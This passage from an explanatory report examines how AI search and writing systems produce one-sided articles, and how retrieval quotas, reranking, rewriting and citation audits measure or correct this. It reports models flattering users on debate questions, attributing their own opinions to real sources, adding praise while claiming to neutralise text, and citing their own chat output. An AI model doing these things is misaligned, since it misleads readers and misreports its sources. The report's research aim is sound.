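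Yang and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about this situation. The system failed to fill the quota in only ten of 420 cases, and in all ten it lacked a neutral document rather than an opposing one. Opposing documents were always available because the collection came from a website that publishes arguments on both sides of every topic. A search of the open web may not find both sides.

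### What the quota corrected

Most of the effect came from the quota, and the instruction alone had little effect. The table gives the scores at the two highest levels of added documents.

| Added documents | No remedy | Instruction alone | Quota alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4%, supporting | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| 18.9%, supporting | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
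| 14.4%, opposing | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| 18.9%, opposing | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The quota alone moved the score 0.186 to 0.287 closer to zero, while the instruction alone moved it 0.019 to 0.130 closer. An instruction to be fair can't supply missing pages, and neither can the Icelandic service's list of trusted sites. At the lowest level of added documents, even both remedies together made so small a difference that it could be due to chance.

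The remedy also worked with four other models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-31B, Kimi-K2.6 and Llama-4-Maverick). With 18.9% supporting documents added, their scores ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 without the remedy and from +0.045 to +0.063 with it. With opposing documents, the remedy brought all four scores within 0.043 of zero. Three had been between −0.314 and −0.424. The correction was smallest for Gemma, because the opposing documents had moved its score only to −0.095.

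Yang and colleagues also compared the quota with two methods that ignore stance when choosing five documents. One picks at random from the first 20, and the other, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), avoids documents that resemble those already chosen. None of the three methods used the added instruction.

| Selection method | Score, supporting documents added | Score, opposing documents added | Added documents among the five (supporting, opposing) |
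|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 | 1.18, 0.99 |
| Random | +0.330 | −0.234 | 1.27, 1.15 |
| MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 | 1.05, 0.90 |

The quota clearly beat random selection in both directions. It clearly beat MMR only when the added documents were opposing ones, since the other difference could be chance. Oddly, MMR let in fewer of the added documents than the quota did and still produced a stronger tilt against. The likely reason is that documents can differ in wording and argument and yet agree. (The comparison slightly favours the quota, which could search down to rank 50 while the others had to stop at 20.)

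The quota helped even when nobody had tampered with the collection. GPT-5.4 rated the answers' coverage of relevant arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the full method and 4.0 without it, and two human raters also found coverage better with the full method. Ratings for accuracy and support from sources hardly changed. On a graphics processor, labelling 20 documents took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer, and on an ordinary processor it took about 16% as long.

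### What a quota can let in

Classifier errors can make a quota worsen the imbalance it is meant to correct. On a question about electronic voting machines, the system chose five documents that the classifier had labeled as two for, two against and one neutral. In fact, four supported the machines and none opposed them. Two of the supporting documents argued for the machines by criticizing online voting, and the classifier mislabeled them as opposing the machines. Four of the five chosen documents were added ones, compared with three without the remedy. At least one of the five chosen documents was mislabeled in 30.5% of cases when the added documents were supporting and 23.3% when they were opposing. Even so, the average score with the full method was near zero.

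Real web pages would probably be harder to label than the added documents, which had 45 to 82 words and a single clear stance. A web page may run to thousands of words and argue both sides, and the classifier processes at most 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words. A writing system would have to label each passage separately, then decide how to treat a page with passages on both sides.

The answers were only three to five sentences long, too. A long article draws on different passages for each section, and many sections have no proposal to be for or against. "How Verdacide works" is one, while "Should towns ban it?" clearly has sides. The quota also assumes that there are two of them. If one group wants to ban Verdacide, another wants to tax it and a third wants to let each street decide, somebody has to choose which proposal counts as "for". (It also assumes that equal space is the right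 target, which it often isn't for questions of fact.)

A quota selects pages by stance, regardless of quality. The page at rank 34 is included because it opposes Verdacide, but it may be a rant with no evidence, which the article will then set beside the best page on the other side. It may even be an advertisement, such as a rival manufacturer's "Five reasons to avoid Verdacide". The classifier would probably label that page as against, and if better critical pages are scarce, the quota will include it where an ordinary ranking would have left it out.

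Checking for promotional pages before applying the quota would catch some of these, but an overly strict check could wrongly delete the university's page at rank 9 and leave only the rival's advertisement to fill the quota. Marking doubtful pages as fallbacks instead of deleting them reduces that risk. The system can then fill each side's places from clean sources first and, if it has to use the rival's page, tell the model who published it.

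## Drafting and revising without adding tilt

A model can receive a balanced set of pages and still write a one-sided article, because it chooses which pages to rely on, which of their points to repeat and how confidently to state them. Revision can undo some of this, but most methods change the wording. Removing boastful adjectives, for example, doesn't restore one side's case if the draft left it out.

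### What five systems cited

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) followed sources from the search to the finished answer. They gave five systems 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 in each of 11 subjects such as history, music and religion. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini without web search, the same model with web search, Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity's search with a Grok model writing the answers, and ordinary Google search.

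GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and far better ones have replaced it. Google collected the questions in about 2018, and most are about facts rather than opinions.

| | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok | Ordinary Google search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one cited page | 97.0% | 57.8% | 74.5% | 99.8% |
| Questions for which it cited Wikipedia | 49% | 28% | 58% | 81% |
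| Encyclopedias and reference sites, share of sources | 27.3% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Government and institutions | 7.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |

Every system cited Wikipedia most. After Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini favoured Britannica, Reuters and the Associated Press, while Perplexity cited YouTube for 38.1% of questions. Google's two systems drew on Facebook, Quora and Reddit, which the other two almost never cited. When GPT-4o-mini's 100 most cited sites were combined with the top 100 from ordinary Google search, only 25% of the sites were on both lists. Someone who asks two systems the same question may therefore get answers based on almost entirely different sources, and won't be told so.

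### The same caveats, spread more thinly

Huang and colleagues also counted kinds of words in the answers. Tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", became rarer when a system searched the web.

| | GPT-4o-mini, no search | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Positive-emotion words | 4.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
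| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 | 190 |

The drop in tentative words is 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 60% for AI Overviews, though the second comparison is between different companies' models and so isn't purely an effect of searching. Huang and colleagues say that hedging is lost while confident language stays intact, but in their figures words of certainty, such as "always", also became rarer, falling from 1.0% to 0.7% and 0.5%. Because these words fell by a smaller proportion than tentative ones, the ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

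An 87-word answer with 2.5% tentative words has about two of them, and so does a 140-word answer with 1.5%. On average, GPT-4o-mini seems to have kept its caveats and added more claims. The longer answers could still mislead, since a "perhaps" in the first sentence doesn't qualify the five sentences after it.

Less hedging can also be justified, because an answer based on a reliable page warrants less doubt than one a model produces from memory. The audit compared the answers only with one another, so it can't show that a model strips caveats from its sources. That would require comparing the hedging in each answer with the hedging in the pages it cites.

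### How much each cited page contributes

A citation shows that a page was available to the writer, but it doesn't show how much of the answer rests on that page. To estimate this, Huang and colleagues took 1,100 questions per system and did the following:

1. A language model split each answer into single factual statements, about 16 per answer.
2. A program downloaded the cited pages and cut them into blocks of about 100 words.
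3. A second, smaller model estimated the probability that each block supports each statement.
4. For each page and statement, the researchers kept the highest probability from any block. Averaging these over the statements gave the page's coverage score, from 0 to 1.

Equal coverage then measures how unevenly an answer draws on its pages:

equal coverage = (1/*K*) × Σ |*p*ₖ − *p̄*|

*K* is the number of cited pages, *p*ₖ is the coverage score of page *k* and *p̄* is the average score. Despite the name, a higher figure means less equal coverage. Suppose an answer cites three pages with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, so the scores differ from it by 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and equal coverage is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2.

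The real averages were 0.164 for GPT-4o-mini with search, 0.177 for AI Overviews and 0.178 for Perplexity. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and AI Overviews could be due to chance when compared on only the 338 questions that both answered with usable citations.

Unevenness within one answer may be harmless, since some pages are simply more useful. It matters more if the same kind of page loses out every time. Coverage parity tests for this:

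coverage parity = (1/|*A*|) × Σ |*d*ₐ|

*A* is a set of categories, such as short, medium and long pages. For each category *a*, *d*ₐ is the average difference between the score of a page in that category and the average for its answer. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, short pages scored 0.134 below the average, medium pages matched it and long pages scored 0.039 above it, so coverage parity for length is (0.134 + 0 + 0.039) / 3 = 0.058. A parity of zero would mean that length made no difference.

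The separate differences are more informative than the combined figure. Here they are in percentage points:

| Kind of page | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 | +9.6 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| Social media and forums | too few | −22.1 | too few |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (may be chance) | −13.8 | −10.1 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 | −14.4 |
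| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 | +5.0 |

The systems cite Wikipedia most, and their answers also match it more closely than they match the other cited pages. Google's AI Overviews cite forums fairly often, which makes the list of sources look varied, but the text reflects forums 22.1 points less than it reflects the average cited page.

The 13.8-point shortfall for negative pages is the most worrying result for anyone writing about a product or a politician, since criticism tends to be negative in tone. Tone is only a rough guide to criticism, though, because a factual page about a famine will count as negative, and a polite page that recommends against Verdacide, the imaginary weedkiller, may not.

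Most of the length effect comes from how the researchers scored pages. They scored each page by its best-matching block, which favors pages with many blocks. When they averaged the blocks instead, on a smaller sample, the shortfall for short pages went from 14.8 points to a surplus of 1.8 for GPT-4o-mini and shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1 for AI Overviews. If the forum threads they downloaded were short, part of the 22.1 points may have the same cause.

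The coverage score has another limit, which matters more for one-sidedness. It measures how much of the answer a page supports, not how much of the page the answer includes. If an answer gives only the six-week result from the Verdacide trial, the trial report scores close to 1, even though the answer omits the regrowth in spring. Wikipedia may also score well partly because it repeats facts that the model took from other pages. Huang and colleagues call these measures descriptive, and a page's low score may be justified.

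### Where the promotional tone comes from

Wikipedia editors complained about the tone of STORM's articles. STORM's designers mostly blamed the web pages it used as sources, but they didn't test that explanation.

In the audit, GPT-4o-mini used positive words at almost the same rate with search (4.4%) as without it (4.5%), so reading web pages didn't seem to make it more enthusiastic. This is limited evidence, because few people write advertisements about the facts these questions asked for, and the count includes every positive word, whether or not it promotes anything. The pages might have made more difference on a question about hotels.

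Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing contains many examples of praise that probably came from the model. One draft called the founding of Catalonia's statistical office "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Another traced the name of Bacnotan, a town in the Philippines, to a Spanish spelling change, and added that this highlighted "the transformative power of unity", a claim unlikely to have come from a source.

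The editors who wrote the page think this happens because a model tends to produce whatever is statistically likely, and the internet usually describes famous people in grand, general terms. So the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is grander but less informative. This explanation is plausible, but the editors haven't tested it. The page also collects only examples they noticed, so it can't show how common the problem is. They also observe that newer models are more subtly positive than GPT-4, which wrote STORM's articles.

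Revision gives better evidence, because the model starts from a fixed text. According to the advice page, some editors have posted rewrites with a note saying they "removed promotional tone" when the rewrites had added it. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to neutralise a passage that called a photographer "noted", and one version replaced the word with a long phrase that was just as promotional.

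So models add praise of their own, but none of this evidence can show how much of the tilt comes from the model and how much from its sources. The split surely varies with the model and the subject. A sensible writing system would assume both contribute and check the draft as well as the source pages.

### Saying who makes a claim

The simplest revision is to attribute a claim to whoever makes it, which lets readers decide how far to trust it.

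Models can do this well. Ashkinaze and colleagues give the example of a text which stated that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" various conditions. A Wikipedia editor had changed this to "treats", which is if anything more confident. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat". ("Says it treats" would be better still, because "claims" hints that the clinic is wrong.)

Attributing claims on only one side can tilt an article. For example, "Verdacide kills nine dandelions in ten, although critics claim that they grow back" presents the first finding as a fact and the second as a complaint, even though both come from the same trial. For each attributed claim, a reviser should check whether equally well-supported claims on the other side are also attributed.

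The attribution may also be false. According to the advice page, chatbots with web search often attach their own comments to a named source. Its example is "Roger Ebert highlighted the lasting influence", which a chatbot may write whether or not Ebert, a film critic, wrote anything similar. Such a sentence looks more careful than unattributed praise, but a false attribution is worse because it misreports what someone said. Any reviser who adds a name has to open the source and check.

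An automatic bias check can mistake an attributed opinion for the article's own. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed models a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. The models marked it as biased, and GPT-4 explained that the sentence stated an opinion as a fact, although the sentence attributed the opinion to the advertisement. A revision step that relied on such a check would tend to delete criticism, including criticism that the article needs.

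### Neutral rewriting

A neutral rewrite replaces loaded wording and keeps the content. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested how well language models find and fix bias, using passages that Wikipedia editors had changed for breaking the site's neutrality rule.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Medium were poor at detecting bias. Shown an equal mix of biased passages and editors' corrected versions, they achieved at best 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Including Wikipedia's rules in the instructions made no clear difference. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium erred towards calling them neutral. The models did best when a passage contained an obviously subjective word, such as "brilliant". All three are now old, and current models may well do better, though the task is also hard for people.

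Fixing the passages went better. GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased passages under four sets of instructions. On average, it removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were also removed by the editors. Not counting minor words such as "the", the editors typically removed 2.4 words and added 1.4, whereas GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0.

One editor, for instance, had only deleted the word "unfortunately", while GPT-4 deleted it and changed much else. Any added word may introduce a claim that the source doesn't support, so somebody has to check the rewrite against the source again. Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped somewhat. With the simpler of two prompting methods, the share of GPT-4's deletions that matched the editors' rose from 37% to 47%, but the share of the editors' deletions that GPT-4 also made fell from 77% to 67%.

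Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 ordinary readers an original passage with two revisions, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The readers chose GPT-4's heavier edit as the more neutral about 70% of the time. They also tended to find it more fluent, and the researchers suspect that its corrections to grammar and style influenced the votes. The fact that a rewrite seems neutral is therefore weak evidence that it is, particularly when the reader hasn't seen the sources.

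Several systems include a neutral rewriting step. In *On the effective transfer of knowledge from English to Hindi Wikipedia*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) retrieved passages from published biographies, which often admire their subjects, and had Llama 3 neutralise the tone before adding the passages to an article.

In *AutoJourn*, Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2026) instead leave the rewriting until the end. Their system writes a news article from an online discussion, and a classifier estimates the probability that each sentence is biased. A small model rewrites the sentences the classifier flags, and a larger model rewrites any that the small one fails to fix. The rewriting reduced the estimated probability of bias by 82% to 92%, depending on the models.

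The score overstates how close the problem is to being solved, because it comes from the classifier, which assesses one sentence at a time. The classifier can detect a loaded phrase, but not that the article never mentions the other side.

### A neutral sentence with the same gap

Suppose the manufacturer's website contains the first sentence in this table. The other rows revise it in turn.

| Version | Sentence |
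|---|---|
| Original | Trusted by gardeners everywhere, Verdacide delivers outstanding results, wiping out nine in ten dandelions in just six weeks. |
| Attributed | The manufacturer says that Verdacide kills nine in ten dandelions within six weeks. |
| Neutral | In a university trial on forty lawns, Verdacide killed nine in ten dandelions within six weeks. |
| Complete | In a university trial on forty lawns, Verdacide killed nine in ten dandelions within six weeks, but most had grown back by the following spring. Lawns whose owners merely mowed higher had no more dandelions than the sprayed ones. |

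The neutral version would probably pass a bias classifier, but it is as one-sided as the original. It may even mislead more people, because most of us trust a university more than an advertisement.

The last version contains information that isn't in the first sentence, so rewording the first sentence can't produce it. The reviser has to go back to the trial report and look for what the draft left out. If the search never found the report, the reviser has to search again.

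### Choosing among several drafts

A model writes a different draft each time, and some drafts include more of the sources than others, so reranking generates several drafts, scores them and keeps the best.

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, tested it on political opinion. Each task gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, about five passages by people on one side of an issue and asked for a short summary of that side's view. Good summaries needed two qualities:

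coverage = the side's key points included / all its key points

faithfulness = the side's key points included / all key points in the summary

If the passages make four key points, and a summary contains two of them and one that isn't in the passages, its coverage is 2/4 and its faithfulness is 2/3.

For reranking, the model wrote nine summaries, and a second model scored each for both qualities. The researchers also tried two popular prompting methods, one where the model criticised and revised its own summary and one where several copies of the model debated. They also trained the model on pairs of its own summaries to prefer the higher-scoring one. Human annotators then counted the key points in a sample of the results.

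| Method | Points included | Points left out | Unsupported points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Self-criticism | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Debate | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| Best of nine drafts | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Training on its own best drafts | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Every method worked from the same passages, so the differences come from the writing alone. The best of nine drafts included 15% more points than a single draft, and drafts from the trained model included 29% more. The prompting methods had little effect. Similarly, an instruction to be balanced had little effect when the retrieved pages were skewed.

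Even the best method left out more than it included. Some of that is inevitable in a short summary, and a newer, larger model would probably leave out less. But with a single draft, the choice of which points to drop is partly luck.

The method also depends on the scorer. Ri and colleagues tested possible scorers on 370 summaries whose true quality they knew. For coverage, a language model's scores correlated fairly well with the true ones (0.71), but when choosing between two summaries of the same material, the model picked the worse one about a quarter of the time.

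These figures concern how fully a summary presents one side, so they don't measure balance between sides. An article-writing system could adapt the method by scoring each draft separately for every side. Say the sources contain five points for Verdacide and four against:

| Draft | Points for | Points against | Total | Lower of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 9 | 25% |
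| B | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 9 | 60% |

The drafts have equal total coverage, but a rule that ranks them by minimum coverage would select B. Ri and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and it is meant to produce equal space, which doesn't suit every question. It also requires a list of each side's points, which the system has to compile from the sources before drafting. None of the nine drafts will include a point that the sources leave out.

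### Human editing

Unlike these methods, an experienced editor can open a source, notice what the draft left out and judge whether it matters. But this takes a lot of work, and English Wikipedia has decided not to take it on, even though it has more volunteers for it than almost anyone.

Since March 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has prohibited editors from using a model to generate or rewrite article content, on the grounds that such text often violates the site's core content policies. The earlier rule banned only new articles written from scratch. More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). The ban was still in force in October (IBTimes UK, *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, 2026). German Wikipedia had adopted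 its own broad ban in February, with almost two-thirds of the vote (heise online, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*).

The English guideline has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias, under separate guidance. They may also let it suggest changes to their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content. The March text called these changes "refinements", and Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the narrower "basic copyedits". The guideline cautions that even then a model can change the meaning so that the cited sources no longer support the text. The extra deletions and additions that Ashkinaze and colleagues found suggest that the caution is reasonable.

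Cleaning up a bad draft is laborious, and checking it line by line can easily take longer than writing a short article from the sources. Wiki Education, a charity that supports students who write for Wikipedia, found that its own programme had contributed faulty AI-written articles. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how staff moved recent work back into draft space, cut articles down to stubs when most of the text failed verification, and proposed others for deletion. Other editors then reversed several of those proposals.

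Editors of machine-written drafts should leave the wording until last. Boastful language is the easiest fault to see, as the editors who reviewed STORM's articles showed, and it is often the first sign that a passage relies on a poor source or that the model has made something up. For example, an editor who starts by deleting "outstanding" from the Verdacide sentence removes the best reason to open the trial report. The advice page likewise asks editors not to treat signs of AI writing in general as the problem, because "that could just make detection harder".

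## Checking a finished article for one-sidedness

A reviewer of a finished article usually sees only the text and its citations, not the search queries or the pages that the system discarded. Reading the article for signs of bias doesn't work well, because a reader who doesn't know the subject finds nothing to object to in calm prose. The reviewer has to examine the article's parts separately and compare them with outside evidence.

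### A procedure for reviewers

1. Before reading the article, list what it ought to contain. An independent test, a reference work or a review of the research will usually supply the main findings and positions.
2. Split the article into claims, each stating one thing, and set aside filler such as "Every gardener knows the feeling".
3. Write down the question that readers want answered, and label each claim as for, against or neutral.
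4. Open the source behind each claim. Check that it supports the claim, then read on to see what the article left out.
5. Group the sources by owner, and then by where their information came from.
6. Measure how much of the article the largest group carries.
7. Look for whatever is on the list but not in the article, first in the cited pages and then with new searches, including searches for criticism.

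An experiment in *Super Research* (Dong, You and colleagues, 2026) supports making the list first. The researchers removed one to three facts from research reports, or added some, and then had the reports scored. The scores moved in the right direction in only 14.8% to 22.2% of cases when a language model rated each report's breadth and depth out of ten, but in 57.4% to 79.6% when the researchers scored the reports against a map of facts and conclusions that experts had helped to compile. The comparison favours the map because the altered facts came from it, but a reviewer with a good list has the same advantage.

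To group sources by owner, the reviewer has to look up who runs each site, because web addresses show only some of the connections. Żatuchin counted citations by full host name and then by registered domain, which combines a company's shop and blog if they share a domain. This lowered the share of sites that supplied 80% of the citations from 21.0% to 18.4%, but a company that owns three domains still counts as three sources.

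Content on sites with different owners may also come from the same source. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* reports a test in which a vendor was paid $14 to promote a research topic invented for the test. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts about it across five platforms, and within an hour an AI search service had cited one. An article that cited posts from all five platforms would still be relying on one source.

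### The eight measures in DeepTRACE

DeepTRACE automates much of steps 2 to 4. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used it in August 2025 to test nine public systems on 303 questions. They took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of disputes, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the other 135.

A language model splits an answer into statements, labels the ones that address the question, and fills in a grid showing which of the listed sources support each statement. A second grid shows which sources each statement cites. The measures are calculated from these grids and labels, and the researchers set a threshold for acceptable performance on each measure.

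| Measure | Definition | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Lacks a statement for or a statement against (debate questions only) | Under 20% of answers |
| Overconfident answer | One-sided, and in the most confident of five tones | Under 20% of answers |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that address the question | At least 90% |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that the text never cites | Under 5% |
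| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | Under 10% |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to support the relevant statements | At least 80% |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | At least 90% |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations as a share of all the accurate citations possible | At least 50% |

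Citation accuracy and thoroughness are easy to confuse. If four of an answer's seven citations are correct, its accuracy is 4/7. If its sources support its statements in ten places altogether, those four correct citations give it a thoroughness of 4/10.

Here are the results for five deep research agents, with GPT-5's ordinary web search for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | GPT-5 | YouChat | Perplexity | Gemini | Copilot | GPT-5 web search |
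|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | 54.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 80.1 | 94.8 | 69.7 |
| Overconfident answers | 15.2 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| Relevant statements | 87.5 | 45.5 | 22.5 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 41.1 |
| Uncited sources | 0.0 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 14.5 | 32.6 | 51.7 |
| Unsupported statements | 12.5 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 53.6 | 90.2 | 58.9 |
| Source necessity | 87.5 | 63.2 | 5.5 | 33.1 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
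| Citation accuracy | 79.1 | 72.3 | 58.0 | 50.3 | 62.1 | 31.4 |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5 | 83.5 | 9.1 | 27.1 | 13.2 | 17.9 |

The other three systems were the search modes of Perplexity, You.com and BingChat. Perplexity did worst of these. It gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of debate questions, and its answers were nearly always very confident.

Copilot's agent gave one-sided answers most often and never gave overconfident ones, so readers could not have told from its cautious tone that a side was missing. GPT-5's agent had the best citations by a clear margin but still gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions.

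A few of the numbers look doubtful. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. GPT-5's agent scores exactly 87.5% on three different measures, which could be a copying error.

### How far to trust the one-sidedness rate

An answer passes if it contains at least one opposing statement, so long answers pass more easily. Suppose each relevant statement has an independent 2% chance of going against the slant of the question and otherwise agrees with it. An answer with five relevant statements will then count as one-sided about 90% of the time, and an answer with 124 only about 8% of the time, although both are equally slanted.

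Those lengths are realistic. Multiplying each system's average number of statements by its share of relevant ones gives about five relevant statements for Copilot's agent and 124 for GPT-5's. Gemini's agent had about three, and the second-highest rate of one-sidedness after Copilot's. These averages cover all 303 questions, so they are only a rough guide to the debate questions. Some of the gap between 54.7% and 94.8% may come from length. A reviewer should report how many claims fall on each side, not just whether both sides appear.

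An answer can also fail this measure even though it did what the user asked. When the researchers asked GPT-5's agent the debate question "why should we ban bottled water?", it argued for a ban, and when they asked why we should not ban it, the agent argued against one. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this sycophantic, meaning that the agent sides with the user. That is a fair worry if people take the answer for a neutral report, but someone preparing for a debate may want a one-sided case.

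The check also depends on how reliable the judging model is. Its ratings of confidence correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings on 100 answers. Its ratings of whether a source supports a statement correlated at 0.62 with people's on 100 pairs. If half of those pairs were truly supported, and errors were equally common among supported and unsupported pairs, a correlation of 0.62 would mean the model misjudged about one pair in five. The researchers published no such figure for the "for" and "against" labels, which the one-sidedness rate depends on.

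Dong and colleagues offer a newer comparison, from 2026, though with a different measure and with some models older than GPT-5. Unlike DeepTRACE's rule, their objectivity score allows for uneven evidence:

objectivity = 100 − 5 × (|*S*ᴀ − *G*ᴀ| + |*S*ʙ − *G*ʙ|)

The score compares how strongly the evidence supports each of two opposing positions, on a scale from 0 to 10, with how strongly the report supports them. It ranges from 0 to 100, and a report that matches the evidence scores 100, even if it favours one position. If the evidence supports the positions at 8 and 3, and a report supports them at 10 and 0, the errors are 2 and 3, which add up to 5 and give a score of 75.

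All 12 systems scored between 30 and 37, which means errors of about 13 or 14 points out of a possible 20. These low scores may be due less to bias than to reports often missing the dispute altogether. A report that doesn't mention a dispute in which both positions deserve a 7 would be off by 14 points and score 30.

### How much of an article one source carries

The simplest measure is the largest source's share of the citations. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, adds up the squares of every source's share. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports an HHI of 0.094 for ByteDance's Doubao app, of which 0.082 comes from a single site that received 28.6% of the citations. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally cited sources that would produce the same HHI, in this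 case about 11.

Dong and colleagues use two measures designed for single reports. Source dominance shows how unevenly a report spreads its citations:

source dominance = 100 × (1 − *H* / log₂ *n*), where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of sources cited and *p*ᵢ is source *i*'s share of the citations. *H* is the entropy of these shares, which is highest when they are all equal. The score is 0 when every source gets the same number of citations and approaches 100 when one source gets nearly all of them.

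Narrative monopolization is the share of a report's sections in which its most widespread source appears:

narrative monopolization = 100 × max (*k*ᵢ / *K*)

*K* is the number of sections and *k*ᵢ is the number that cite source *i*.

| System | Source dominance | Narrative monopolization |
|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | 5.68 | 32.33 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 4.85 | 39.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search tool | 2.08 | 65.42 |
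| Llama 3.3 70B with a search tool | 57.51 | 62.66 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had the best source dominance score of the systems measured but the worst monopolization score. It found few sources and cited them evenly throughout. Source dominance measures only how evenly a report cites its sources, so a report that cites two pages ten times each gets a perfect 0. It's best to calculate both scores.

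Both measures also treat every source as independent. So does equal coverage, which compares how much of an answer each cited page supports. A company can appear less dominant by spreading the same material over several sites, so the reviewer should group related sources before calculating any of the three measures.

### Grokipedia as a test case

When one model writes a whole encyclopedia, checking thousands of its articles together can reveal patterns that are invisible in a single article. *What did Elon change?* compares 883,858 articles from Grokipedia's launch version with Wikipedia's. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations and 12.7% of Wikipedia's. For generally unreliable sources, the figures were 5.4% and 2.9%. Grokipedia cited at least one blacklisted site in 5.5% of its articles, compared with 0.6% for Wikipedia. Among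 Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics, the share was 21.7%.

The ratings are Wikipedia's own, so the comparison favors Wikipedia. But Wikipedia also did better on scores that combine several outside ratings, with 27.4% of its citations going to the better-rated sites, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The per-article figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, since articles with twice as many citations have more chances to include a bad one. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations.

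Grokipedia's citations were, if anything, less concentrated than Wikipedia's. Its 100 most-cited sites supplied 25.2% of its citations, compared with 30.4% for Wikipedia. A low concentration score therefore does not show whether the sources are good.

The study also found 1,050 links to conversations with Grok, the model that wrote the articles. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, cites a chat that begins "Can you dig up some dirt on Guy Verhofstadt please?" The web address makes the source look like a social network, but the cited text is Grok's own answer to a one-sided request.

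A newer audit partly conflicts with earlier findings about the kinds of sources Grokipedia cites. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, revised October 2026) compared 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited articles with Grokipedia's versions from September 2026. Grokipedia relied proportionally less on academic and journalistic sources, and more on user-generated content, think tanks and campaigning organisations. At launch, however, 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

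The two studies differ in their samples, versions and methods. The launch study classified sources by website, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified them by the work cited, so a CNN report on YouTube counts as journalism. Classifying by work is better for a reviewer, who wants to know who produced the information.

Vlahos and colleagues had their four model judges rate articles on politicians from −2 (strongly biased against) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), then compared the ratings with experts' assessments of each politician's party. In Grokipedia, ratings were 0.22 higher for each standard deviation (a typical difference between parties) that a politician's party was further to the economic right. Wikipedia's ratings showed no clear link to economic position but were slightly higher, by 0.08, for politicians from parties that support gay rights. A reviewer could not have found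 either pattern from one politician's article.

### A worked audit

Suppose a deep research agent has written an article on getting rid of dandelions. The article has 64 statements, of which 60 are claims and four are filler. It has 40 citations to ten pages, each on a different website. Much of the article is about Verdacide.

| Source | Citations |
|---|---|
| Verdacide's product site | 9 |
| "Lawn Advice Centre", run by Verdacide's maker | 8 |
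| "Dandelion Facts", also run by the maker | 5 |
| Three shops that reprint the maker's press release | 2 each |
| Report of a university trial | 4 |
| Gardening magazine | 3 |
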